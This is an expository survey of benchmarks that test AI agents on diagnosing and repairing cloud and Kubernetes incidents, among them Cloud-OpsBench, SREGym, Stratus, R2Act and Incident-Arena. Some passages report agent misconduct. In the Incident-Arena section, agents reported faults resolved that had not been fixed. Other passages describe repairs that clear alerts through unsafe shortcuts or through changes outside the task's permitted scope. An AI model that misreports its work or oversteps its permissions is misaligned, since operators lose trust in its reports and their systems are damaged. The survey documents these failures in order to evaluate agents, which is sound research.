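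Small gaps between models on this leaderboard mean little. With 59 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% could be as high as 6.5 percentage points if each model tends to get the same result on all three attempts at a task. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all models face the same tasks, but a lead of 0.6 points could still easily be due to chance. The leaderboard also combines public and private tasks, so readers cannot tell from it whether newer models have gained from seeing the public ones in training.

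### Cloud-OpsBench: replaying a system's answers

ITBench-AA and OpenRCA give the agent a collection of files, whereas an engineer on call usually queries a running system one question at a time and has to work out what to ask next. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this kind of investigation with recordings.

The researchers injected each fault into a real Kubernetes cluster and checked that it had the intended effect. The check matters because Kubernetes can hide a fault. For example, if they bar a pod from one machine, Kubernetes may start it on another. They rejected 46 of 800 planned faults because the symptoms were unstable or impossible to diagnose. The remaining 754 cases cover 57 types of fault.

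For each case, the team ran 12 diagnostic tools on the broken system and stored the responses. These include tools that list pods, fetch a service's logs, test a connection or read source code. Cases average 599 stored responses for OnlineBoutique, a web shop with 11 services, and 1,708 for TrainTicket, a railway booking system with 41. When an agent uses a tool, it receives the stored response. If the query wasn't recorded, the agent gets an error or an empty result.

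The agent receives a description of the failure, a list of permitted components, and a list of permitted fault types. It succeeds if it chooses the right item from each list. The lists make the task easier than diagnosing a real incident, where nobody supplies the possible faults.

#### Scoring the evidence

Wang and colleagues also score the investigation. For every case, they drew up a graph of the facts that an agent needs to justify the diagnosis. In one case, the web shop's currency service is unreachable. Other programs normally reach it through a Kubernetes object called a Service, which finds pods by their labels. This Service requires the labels app=currencyservice and env=production, but the pods lack the second label, so it has nowhere to send requests.

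The graph for this case contains four facts:

- M1: the Service has no pods behind it.
- M2: the Service requires both labels.
- M3: the pods lack env=production.
- M4: the application's configuration file shows both the required labels and the pods' actual labels.

The evidence is complete when the agent has established

M1 and (M4 or (M2 and M3)).

So an agent can read the configuration file or inspect the Service and the pods separately. It can also make extra queries without losing credit.

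"Coverage" measures how much of this formula an agent has satisfied. It averages the scores of parts joined by "and" and takes the higher score of alternatives joined by "or". Suppose an agent finds M1 and M2 but never looks at the pods' labels. The part in brackets scores max(0, (1 + 0)/2) = 0.5, so coverage is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. "Closure" equals 1 only if the whole formula holds, so here it is 0. The agent can still guess that the labels do not match and submit the right diagnosis.

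This kind of scoring depends on the quality of the graphs. Two reviewers with experience in Kubernetes operations checked each one, and a third settled disagreements. They revised 9.4% of the graphs.

#### Accuracy and closure

The team tested eleven models in a simple harness with a limit of 20 steps. Accuracy here means naming both the component and the type of fault. Five of the models show the range:

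| Model | OnlineBoutique accuracy | OnlineBoutique closure | TrainTicket accuracy | TrainTicket closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

GLM-5.1 had the best accuracy on the web shop, and GPT-5 had the best on the booking system. A ranking that pooled the two applications would hide this difference. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examines this problem across several benchmarks.

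GPT-5 named the right cause with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases. It named the right cause with complete evidence in only about 35% and 39%. Qwen3-14B more often had the opposite problem, collecting all the evidence but naming the wrong cause in 21.7% and 18.1% of cases, so high closure does not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

A low closure score could mean that the graphs omitted a valid line of reasoning. To check, Wang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen runs in which an agent gave the right answer without completing the evidence. In 73%, the agent stopped at an informative log line or event without tracing it to the defect. In another 22%, it guessed from evidence that fitted several faults. In only 5% did it reach the answer through valid reasoning that the graph omitted.

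The missing evidence would matter more if the agent had to repair the fault or identify it without a list of options. In one TrainTicket case, the login service tries to reach its database on port 34001. The agent saw the refused connections and correctly diagnosed a wrong port, but it never looked up the port the database uses, 3306, so it would have needed another query to write the repair. In an OnlineBoutique case, a service's response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the agent correctly chose "artificial delay" from the list of faults. It had not opened the source code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. Without the list, it would probably have had to read the code.

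Wang and colleagues mark a diagnosis by elimination as incomplete because they think an agent should see the defect directly before anyone acts on its answer. That standard is sensible for an agent that carries out its own repairs, but stricter than necessary if an engineer will check the diagnosis.

#### Where the agents struggled

Average accuracy hides large differences between kinds of fault. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard faults there are overloaded pods and slow or unreliable networks. Every component can look healthy while the slowdown spreads through many services. The best of the eleven models diagnosed 29% of the hard faults. Slightly more than half of all Cloud-OpsBench cases are easy, so the overall score would poorly predict how well an agent does at a company whose outages are mostly slowdowns.

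Some wrong diagnoses resulted from the agent's own mistakes. In one type of error, the agent tested a connection on the wrong port and could then treat the failed test as a symptom of the incident. Agents also overlooked absences that were evidence, such as a service having no pods behind it or a failed component no longer writing logs.

Examples of past investigations improved accuracy on only one of the applications. Three models received records of three successful investigations of similar symptoms. On OnlineBoutique, average accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 and closure from 0.62 to 0.75. On TrainTicket, accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.56, although closure improved a little. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so a past investigation may lead the agent to the wrong one.

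A more persistent harness had a larger effect on the evidence. With GLM-5.1 and up to 50 tool calls per case, closure on TrainTicket was 0.38 with the simple harness and 0.81 with OpenAI's Codex. Accuracy rose less, from 0.55 to 0.67, and Codex used about 60% more tokens. The harness may therefore also partly explain why GPT-5 stops early.

### How investigations go wrong

Closure shows which facts an agent failed to collect, but not how it went wrong. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) followed agents step by step through 5,000 runs. They took 500 recorded TrainTicket failures from the RCABench benchmark and mapped each fault's path from the faulty service to the one that raised the alarm. They then ran nine harnesses with the model Qwen3.5-Plus and repeated one, ThinkDepth.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

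Sonnet named a correct service in 90.0% of cases, compared with 79.2% for Qwen in the same harness. These scores are much higher than those on ITBench-AA, but the scoring rules differ. If an incident has two root causes, an agent that names only one of them passes here but would score 0 on ITBench-AA.

The agents also had to map how the fault had spread, and Lu and colleagues compared the links in each map with the true ones by F1. Even among runs that named a correct service, no combination of model and harness averaged more than 0.67. Replacing Qwen with the stronger Sonnet raised accuracy by almost 11 points but barely changed this average, which went from 0.66 to 0.67.

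Qwen's diagnoses were less accurate when the fault was farther from the alarm. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, it was right in 89.5% of cases when the fault was two steps from the alarm and in 57.1% when it was five steps away. Sonnet's accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.2% at two steps to 85.7% at five.

Failed investigations tended to be longer, as they were on ITBench-AA. Qwen in Claude Code averaged 62.7 rounds when it was wrong and 51.3 when it was right. Agents often spent the extra rounds on services the fault had not affected, or on repeating shallow queries. In successful runs, they stayed closer to the fault's path and used the results of one query to choose the next.

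Lu and colleagues then read all 154 failed ThinkDepth.ai runs and coded their mistakes. A run could contain several:

| Mistake | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Misread what the telemetry meant, for example by confusing the calling service with the one it called | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Claimed that a fault had passed between two services without checking the traces | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Blamed the service with the loudest symptoms | 42.0% | 32.7% |
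| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Did not compare the system with its healthy state | 26.0% | 51.9% |

Lu and colleagues used this list to build DiagGuard, a harness add-on that checks whether a diagnosis rests on evidence. They tried it on two other benchmarks, with two models and six harnesses. Accuracy rose in every configuration tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, and the mistakes on the list became less common. This is firmer evidence than the failure counts from ITBench runs, because they changed the agents and measured the result. However, the gain varied too much for a developer to predict it for a new agent.

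### Recordings or live systems

A recording gives every agent the same evidence, and it lets researchers repeat the test cheaply and check exactly which facts an agent had seen. However, researchers never see the agent act or the system respond.

Clark and colleagues, whose SREGym uses live systems, object that static datasets test whether an agent can detect and analyse a failure, but not whether it can resolve one. They also criticise scoring by fixed labels because, in their experience, agents often word a correct diagnosis differently from the label and get no credit for it. Recorded incidents can be scored in other ways, however, so this second objection applies only to the scoring method.

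Wang and colleagues reply that a live test may not compare agents fairly. Even when researchers inject the same fault with the same settings, its severity, duration and reach can vary with how busy the system is, where Kubernetes has placed the pods and which requests are being retried. Two agents tested an hour apart may therefore face different incidents. Repeating the test gives a better average, but researchers have to set up and break the system again each time.

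This reply is a convincing defence of using recordings to compare diagnoses, but it does not address the objection about repair. Wang and colleagues do not claim to test repair, and they agree that the variation in live systems is useful for testing whether an agent can cope with uncertainty.

The recordings also leave out some diagnostic problems. Each covers a single fault over a short period, so an agent never has to separate two simultaneous faults or compare today's traffic with last month's. It also cannot wait ten minutes to see whether the fault is getting worse.

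An agent working from a recording also cannot test a hypothesis by making a change. In the currency service example, an agent on a live system that suspected a label mismatch could add the missing label to a pod and see whether requests began to arrive. The result would provide the evidence its diagnosis lacked, and the change would begin the repair. If the guess were wrong, the agent would have altered a healthy component during an outage, and a test on recorded data cannot measure how often that would happen.

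## Tests on live systems: diagnosis followed by repair

Live testbeds let researchers score the repair as well as the diagnosis, and find out how far one depends on the other.

### AIOpsLab: four separate tasks

*AIOpsLab* (2025), an early live benchmark from Microsoft and academic partners, turns each failure into as many as four tasks:

- Detection: decide whether anything is wrong.
- Localization: name the faulty component.
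- Root cause analysis: identify the kind of fault.
- Mitigation: repair the system.

An agent attempts each task in a separate run and gets a separate score. For repairs, a program checks the state of the whole system, since an action that fixes one service can break another. Some of the 48 problems use systems with no fault, and most agents raised false alarms on them.

Surprisingly, an agent can score higher on repair than on diagnosis. On Microsoft's *Leaderboard*, the GPT-4 agent Flash solved 54.55% of its repair tasks but only 36.36% of its root-cause tasks. OpsAgent, a stronger entry, scored 83.34% on root causes and 66.67% on repairs. Because the tasks are separate, these figures do not show whether Flash repaired failures it could not explain. Clark and colleagues object to separating diagnosis from repair because early evidence in a real incident shapes later decisions. In SREGym,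 the agent does both in a single run.

### SREGym: broken disks, noise and combined failures

Earlier live tests mostly broke the application or its settings, but SREGym also breaks the layers underneath. It can simulate a disk with unreadable sectors, make a program's requests to the operating system fail, or misuse the software that manages a database.

The benchmark has 47 basic faults and 139 pods to put them in. Not every fault fits every pod, but 3,623 combinations work, and the 90 published problems use about 2.5% of them. Researchers could draw on the rest if developers began tuning agents to the published set. But the combinations are mostly of one kind, since 3,475 place a Kubernetes-level fault in a pod and only nine involve a machine's hardware or operating system.

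In runs with noise, SREGym starts two harmless disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. It might restart an unrelated pod, delay some network traffic or load a machine with other work. The agent sees the symptoms of these disturbances alongside those of the real fault.

Some problems combine several faults. In one, a scheduling error keeps a monitoring pod from starting while a wrong port breaks a social network's user service. Only the wrong port affects customers, so the agent should deal with it first. In others, several components fail together because they share a broken dependency.

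#### A retry storm

The metastable failures, which continue after their trigger has gone, are the most elaborate. One of them takes place in a demonstration hotel booking application:

1. SREGym configures the services to wait only 50 milliseconds for a connection and to retry up to 30 times.
2. It sends the application 3,000 requests a second, which leaves little spare capacity.
3. It briefly loads the processors, so the services respond more slowly and calls begin to time out.
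4. The services retry all these calls at about the same time. If each request led to one failing call with 30 retries, they would add 90,000 calls a second.
5. The processor load ends, but the retries keep the services too busy to answer in time, so calls go on failing.

Clark and colleagues pair the trigger in each metastable problem with a limit on processor power or memory. The limit produces no error message or failed trace, so an agent finds it only by reading the deployment's configuration. The intended repair corrects the retry settings, removes the limit, and restarts the application to clear the accumulated calls, because correcting the settings alone does not end the retry storm.

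### How SREGym scores an answer

The model judge grades each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about it:

| Part | Questions |
|---|---|
| Location | Does the diagnosis name the component where the fault began? Does it separate that component from those that failed as a result? Does it avoid naming a healthy component as the origin? |
| Nature | Does it identify what went wrong, such as a wrong port? Does it give details, such as the port number? Does it avoid proposing a different type of fault? |
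| Scope | Does it avoid blaming uninvolved components? Does it include every component that contributed or suffered? Does it describe the symptoms correctly? |

Each part's score is its share of "yes" answers, and the total is the average of the three parts:

S = (s_location + s_nature + s_scope) / 3

A diagnosis passes if S is at least 7/9, which means at least seven "yes" answers. An agent that gets a whole part wrong scores at most 6/9, so it fails.

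Suppose the user service has a wrong port. An agent that identifies this fault but leaves out the port number loses one question and passes. An agent that blames the service's memory limit loses all three questions about the nature of the fault, so it fails even though it named the right service. An agent that correctly identifies the port fault but also blames one healthy service would probably lose two questions and still pass. On ITBench-AA, blaming that extra service would halve its score.

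To test the judge, a human expert graded 100 diagnoses. The default judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached the same verdict on 95 of them. Clark and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement of about 0.5, an observed agreement of 0.95 gives κ = (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert on 85 diagnoses (κ = 0.70) and Kimi K2.5 on 88 (κ = 0.76).

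GPT-5.4 and Kimi agreed on 97. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the verdict depends mainly on the checklist and little on the choice of judge. But the two models agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the expert, so they evidently made some of the same mistakes. Sonnet is a better judge by this test. However, it graded some agents that ran on Sonnet, and the published agreement figures do not show whether it was more lenient with them. An error rate of around 5% is also larger than some of the gaps between agents.

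Each problem has its own program for checking the repair. The program inspects the fault and the system's health, and tests whether users' requests succeed.

### Results by agent

Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of harness and model, with three runs per problem and a limit of 30 minutes per run. Each cell gives the success rate without noise, then with it:

| Harness and model | Diagnosis | Repair | Both in the same run |
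|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Without noise, changing the model made more difference than changing the harness. In Stratus, replacing Kimi with Sonnet doubled the share of runs in which both the diagnosis and the repair succeeded. With Claude Code instead of Stratus, Sonnet's share was only six points higher, and it used 1.8 times as many tokens. Stratus filters the telemetry before the model reads it, while the two coding harnesses give the model much more of it unprocessed.

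Noise lowered diagnosis scores for every combination, by about ten points for the three stronger ones. In the runs that Clark and colleagues read, the agents tended to settle on the first plausible abnormality. In one problem, the web shop's frontend lacks a setting it needs to send requests. No run of Stratus or Claude Code inspected the frontend. Stratus raised the low memory limit of another service, while Claude Code investigated the tracing software.

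Agents made the same mistake even when they had seen the evidence. In another problem, someone has changed a database's password, and a service that depends on it keeps crashing. The agents saw that the service could reach the database over the network but could not log in, which points to a password problem. They often blamed a memory shortage anyway. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times and still blamed memory.

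Repair held up better under noise, except in Stratus with Sonnet, where it fell by 17 points.

### New kinds of failure

The 90 problems fall into three groups: 34 that the team carried over from AIOpsLab and ITBench, 43 that resemble those but use other applications or components, and 13 with kinds of failure that the older suites lack. Without noise, the share of runs with both a correct diagnosis and a successful repair was:

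| Harness and model | Carried over | Similar | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The new failures make up only a seventh of the benchmark, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on familiar ones. For a company whose worst outages involve hardware or overload, the last column is more relevant.

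Claude Code's fall came entirely from diagnosis, where its rate dropped from 74.5% on the older problems to 38.5% on the new ones. Its repair rate rose slightly, from 71.6% to 74.4%. Stratus with Sonnet and Codex did worse on the new problems in both diagnosis and repair.

Each figure in the "New" column is based on only 39 runs of 13 problems. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of the 39 runs without noise and 19 of the 39 with it. Noise should not make a failure easier to diagnose, so this difference suggests that the figures are imprecise. With noise, Claude Code did almost as well on the new failures (48.7%) as on the older ones (52.0%). Without noise, the drop from older to new failures is large in all three stronger combinations and probably real, but its size is uncertain.

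#### The failing disk

In one of the new problems, a machine's disk sometimes returns an error when a program reads from it, and databases on that machine crash with the message "read: input/output error". Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each made three attempts without noise. None of the nine diagnoses scored above 0.22, the equivalent of two "yes" answers out of nine, and all of them scored zero on the nature of the fault.

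The agents blamed dropped connections from a cache, too much user traffic, or an application that did not handle the error properly. None considered that the disk might be defective. Engineers would normally check the operating system's messages or the disk's health record. SREGym's command tool accepts only Kubernetes commands, which makes these checks more awkward, but the agents did not propose them.

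#### The retry storm and its relatives

In the metastable problems, agents usually found the bad application setting, which is visible in traces and configuration files. They almost never found the resource limit. Codex found it in one run, but blamed it for the whole failure and dismissed the application setting as a side effect. No agent explained how the two interacted.

Some agents still repaired the system by correcting the setting and restarting the affected services. Other repairs went badly wrong. In one problem, a setting makes programs clear unused memory far too often. One agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and set out to fix a nonexistent network rule that it thought was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. It never restarted the services.

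SREGym's scores for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 do not show how current agents would cope with such failures, because newer models are now available. Production could also be harder than the test. SREGym's largest application has about 40 services, whereas the biggest internet companies run thousands, and its noise leaves out slow resource exhaustion and partial network failures. Two commercial products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, launched with published SREGym results. Clark and colleagues regard a high score as necessary but not sufficient for giving an agent access to production.

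### Stratus: undo and retry

Stratus had the best repair rate without noise, which Clark and colleagues credit to its ability to undo a failed repair and try another. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the harness, which has separate agents for detection, diagnosis, repair and undoing. Only the repair and undo agents may change the system, and never at the same time.

Stratus measures how bad the situation is by a weighted sum:

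severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Each repair attempt then has three steps:

1. Record the current state of the system and its severity.
2. Carry out a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. Measure the severity again. Keep the changes if it is no higher than before, and otherwise undo them in reverse order.

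In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so Stratus keeps the changes. In another, installing a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, so Stratus undoes the installation, which returns it to 15.

Even after severity falls, Stratus checks that the alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and all components are healthy before treating the incident as over. If the repair has failed, Stratus restores the original state and tries a different plan, up to nine times.

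Chen and colleagues call the rule Transactional No-Regression and prove that the severity before and after each attempt never exceeds its initial value. The proof assumes that undoing restores the earlier state exactly and that nobody else is changing the system. Stratus tries to satisfy the first assumption by blocking or replacing actions it cannot reverse. For example, when the model issues a command to delete a file, Stratus moves the file to a backup volume instead. The researchers acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult, especially for data inside an application or effects on outside systems. The second assumption would not hold in production, where other engineers and programs also make changes.

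The guarantee does not cover what happens during an attempt, either. In the proof, the rise from 15 to 30 counts as hidden because other agents in Stratus never see it, but customers would experience it until the undo finished.

An experiment on 13 AIOpsLab repairs, with GPT-4o as the model, separated the value of retrying from the value of undoing:

| Version of Stratus | Problems repaired | Average time |
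|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

Retrying helped little unless Stratus first reversed the failed attempt. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs leave the system in a worse state, which makes the next attempt harder. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but a difference of six is substantial. The full version took about eleven times as long as a single attempt.

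This dependence on time may explain why noise hurt Stratus with Sonnet so much on SREGym. After a wrong diagnosis, the agent averaged 3.82 repair attempts in runs without noise and 1.61 in runs with noise. Clark and colleagues found that it often ran out of time in the noisy runs.

### Repairs after a wrong diagnosis

SREGym records both results for the same run, so it can show how often an agent fixes a failure that it has misdiagnosed. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet diagnosed 61.5% of runs correctly and repaired 89.2% of those. It misdiagnosed the other 38.5% and still repaired 61.5% of them (the two figures of 61.5% are a coincidence). Its overall repair rate is therefore

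0.615 × 0.892 + 0.385 × 0.615 = 0.785.

The second product is about 0.237, so roughly 30% of the successful repairs (0.237/0.785) followed a wrong diagnosis. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Harness and model, without noise | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Share of successful repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
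| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 89.2% | 61.5% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | 54.1% | 20% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.2% | 34.6% | 16% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 67.9% | 21.7% | 32% |

Repair rates are 28 to 46 points higher when the diagnosis is correct. Clark and colleagues conclude that diagnosis helps guide the repair. It very probably does, but the gap overstates the effect if some problems are easier both to diagnose and to repair.

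Whether a repair after a wrong diagnosis is a flaw depends on how the agent chose the repair. Chen and colleagues argue, as Google's SRE handbook does, that operators should often restore service before investigating the root cause, for example by moving work off a faulty machine, restarting a program or reversing the latest change.

In SREGym, the agent starts the repair without being told whether its diagnosis was right. If its first fix fails, it can see that the failure persists, form a new hypothesis and try again. Stratus with Sonnet made about twice as many attempts after a wrong diagnosis as after a correct one (3.82 against 1.88). With Kimi, it made hardly any more (1.90 against 1.79) and repaired far fewer of the misdiagnosed failures than with Sonnet. In some of the Sonnet repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis, the agent therefore probably worked out the cause while attempting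 the repair.

In other runs, the agent matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding the fault. Restarting may be one such remedy. It was the most common change made by Claude Code and Codex, at about 30% to 40% of their changes. A restart can be the right response, as it is in the retry storm, but it can also succeed because of how a test injects its faults. Stratus solved eight ITBench problems by restarting pods one after another, because the injected faults did not survive a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this might not work on a lasting fault such as a wrong setting or a broken machine.

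A repair that passes SREGym's stricter check is a success for the customer even if the agent's diagnosis was wrong. But an engineer who reads the agent's report may then spend time preventing the wrong problem. The benchmark could require a second diagnosis after the repair, to distinguish agents that found the cause while making the repair from those that fixed the problem by luck.

### Correct diagnoses with the wrong repair

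Agents also sometimes diagnose a fault correctly but fail to repair it. Even in SREGym's noise-free runs, this happened after 11% to 32% of correct diagnoses. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between diagnosis and repair on the R2Act benchmark.

R2Act uses 302 recorded failures of a demonstration web shop, covering eight types of fault. A model reads the logs, metrics and Kubernetes records, then names the faulty service, the type of fault and one recovery plan. The plan consists of an operation (such as restarting a service or reversing a configuration change), the service it applies to, and any details the operation needs. It counts as valid if it matches one of the listed correct plans for that incident.

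Qi and colleagues tested five language models that could look up reference material. These models named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but only 36.8% to 60.3% of their plans were valid. Even when a model had both the service and the type of fault right, its plan was invalid in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases. The gap varied greatly with the fault:

| Fault | Incidents | Right service | Valid plan |
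|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded processor | 36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Failed pod | 36 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Network delay | 13 | 1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Web requests cut off | 39 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.33–1.00 |
| Web requests returning errors | 48 | 0.85–0.98 | 0.15–0.75 |
| Memory shortage | 34 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.29–0.65 |
| DNS lookups failing | 48 | 0.88–1.00 | 0 |
| DNS lookups returning random addresses | 48 | 0.92–1.00 | 0 |

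(The ranges cover the five models.)

No model produced a valid plan for any of the 96 DNS incidents. DNS turns a service's name into a network address. If lookups fail, restarting the service that reports the problem doesn't help, because the lookups will fail again. The valid plan repairs the lookup for a particular dependency.

The zeros are partly due to the strict format. Qi and colleagues note that the DNS plans often omitted the dependency that needed repair. An engineer could ask for the missing name, and an agent on a live system might discover it when its first command failed. Across all faults, 67.9% of invalid plans chose the wrong operation, and 29.7% chose a plausible operation but did not specify the plan properly.

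DNS faults also account for nearly a third of the incidents, which lowers every model's total. The best model, GLM, produced valid plans for 60.3% of all incidents but for about 88% of those without DNS faults. Its diagnoses were nearly perfect, but it barely outscored a fixed rule that assigns one standard remedy to each type of fault. The rule scored 59.9% when Qi and colleagues gave it the correct diagnosis.

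For four of the five models, Qi and colleagues judged the plans without executing them. For the fifth, Qwen, they also injected each fault again on a running cluster, applied the plan and checked the system's health within 75 seconds. All 146 of Qwen's valid plans restored the service, which is good evidence that the listed plans work.

The replay counts a recovery only if the plan was already on the list, so the published results do not show whether any of Qwen's other 156 plans also restored the service. SREGym would have accepted an unlisted plan that removed the fault and left the system healthy.

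R2Act's lower success rates are therefore compatible with SREGym's. R2Act grades one plan from a model that cannot see the plan's effects, while SREGym grades the system's final state after as many attempts as the agent can make in the time allowed. In the Stratus experiment, repeated attempts raised the number of repairs from two to nine. A company whose agent can safely reverse its changes may care more about the eventual repair than about the first attempt. The first plan has to be right if the agent proposes a single plan for an engineer to approve, or if its next command would delete a machine's storage.

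## Whether a repair lasts and stays within bounds

An agent can clear an alert without fixing the underlying fault, or by doing new damage. Suppose an alert fires when more than 10,000 orders are waiting in a shop's queue. An agent could clear it by deleting the waiting orders. It could restart the program that processes them, which would shrink the queue until the same fault stopped the program again. If the program lacked a permission it needed, the agent could give it full administrator rights, which would get the orders moving but leave a security hole. Under ITBench's rule, all three would count as repairs because the alert clears.

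SREGym sets a higher standard by requiring that the fault be gone and the system healthy. But according to a comparison in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), neither benchmark describes a general check that the fix survives a restart or that the agent changed nothing unrelated. The paper's own benchmark tests both.

### Incident-Arena's two gates

Incident-Arena has 20 human-written tasks on three application systems. Thirteen use a 35-pod imitation of the workplace chat service Slack that the team built from scratch. Six use ERPNext, which is business management software, and one uses the online shop software Saleor. ERPNext and Saleor are real products, whereas most earlier live tests used demonstration applications.

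Twelve of the tasks combine two or three faults. In one, chat messages send slowly and stall every minute. One fault is in the message service's pool of database connections, and the other is in the program that schedules database maintenance. If an agent fixed only the connection pool, messages would still stall every minute.

The agent works from a single pod with narrow permissions. It can query metrics and logs, but it can change the system only through the tools the task provides. In some tasks it can also look inside selected pods or rebuild one service. It cannot reach GitHub, where it might find the original source code. It has an hour to make the repair and can declare it complete sooner.

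Scoring starts after the agent has stopped. A run passes only if it gets through two gates:

- The outcome gate measures the service for 180 seconds while new traffic keeps arriving. Error rates, response times and the share of requests that succeed must stay within bounds that the team measured earlier on a healthy system.
- The safety gate restarts the affected service or sets off the fault's trigger again, and checks that the fix is still in place. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task permits and that protected data is intact.

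Programs do all of this scoring, without a model judge. Fu and colleagues do not grade the diagnosis, because grading it by matching text patterns proved unreliable.

The second gate makes a large difference. Across 3,000 runs, the verdicts were:

| | Safety gate passed | Safety gate failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome gate passed | 1,139 | 990 |
| Outcome gate failed | 246 | 625 |

The agents would have passed 71% of runs with the outcome gate alone, but they passed only 38% with both gates. In nearly half of the runs where the service recovered, the agent left a repair that did not last, changed something it should not have, or failed another safety check.

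### Checking the checks

A scoring check can reject a good repair or accept a broken system. To look for both errors, Fu and colleagues ran each of the 20 tasks twice without a real agent, once with a script that applied the reference fix and once with a dummy agent that did nothing. The script passed every task, which shows that all of them are solvable. Kubernetes faults sometimes clear on their own, but the dummy agent failed every task, which shows that these faults persist without a repair.

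One run of each kind could miss a check that occasionally gives the wrong verdict. It also doesn't show that the gates accept every sound repair, though they seem to accept some that differ from the reference. In one task, 40 of 150 runs passed, although only about four contained the full reference fix.

The team also tested whether an agent could pass by reporting a repair that had not happened. They modified an ERPNext task so that an outside process restored the database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test write to the database succeeded in the brief gap before the fault returned. The outcome gate failed all 11. On the normal version of the task, all 17 runs fixed the fault and reported it correctly, so the false reports came from trusting a single successful check, not from general carelessness.

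### Results by model

Fu and colleagues tested ten models, with three runs per task at each available level of reasoning effort. The averages over all levels were:

| Model | Harness | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.0% | 41.0% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 54.0% | 34.5% | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 44.0% | 24.2% | $3.99 |
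| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 39.3% | 17.3% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 37.3% | 18.4% | $2.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 35.7% | 14.9% | $2.30 |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 30.7% | 9.6% | $1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 28.0% | 9.1% | $1.14 |
| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build | 26.3% | 9.5% | $6.27 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 25.6% | 9.0% | $1.49 |

The best configuration was GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort level. The paper gives its pass rate as 64.3% in the abstract and 65% in the conclusion, but the task-by-task results show 36 passes in 60 runs, which is 60%. 36 passes in 56 runs would be 64.3%, so the abstract's figure may leave out four runs.

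Twenty tasks are too few to rank the leaders. The 95% interval is 43% to 74% for GPT-6 Astra's average and 39% to 69% for Claude Opus 5.5's. The two models also succeed on different tasks. On a chat task with three faults, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each passed 13 of 15 runs, while GPT-6 Astra passed none.

GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 supports the same conclusion. If the model had a 59% chance of succeeding on every task, all three attempts would succeed only about 21% of the time (0.59³). The actual figure is 41%, because the model is dependable on some tasks and nearly always fails others.

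### Why correct repairs failed

Fu and colleagues listed the actions in each task's reference fix and tracked whether each agent took them. Agents usually started well, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. Of the 2,967 runs with a usable record, 1,638 included every correct action, but only 966 of those (59%) passed.

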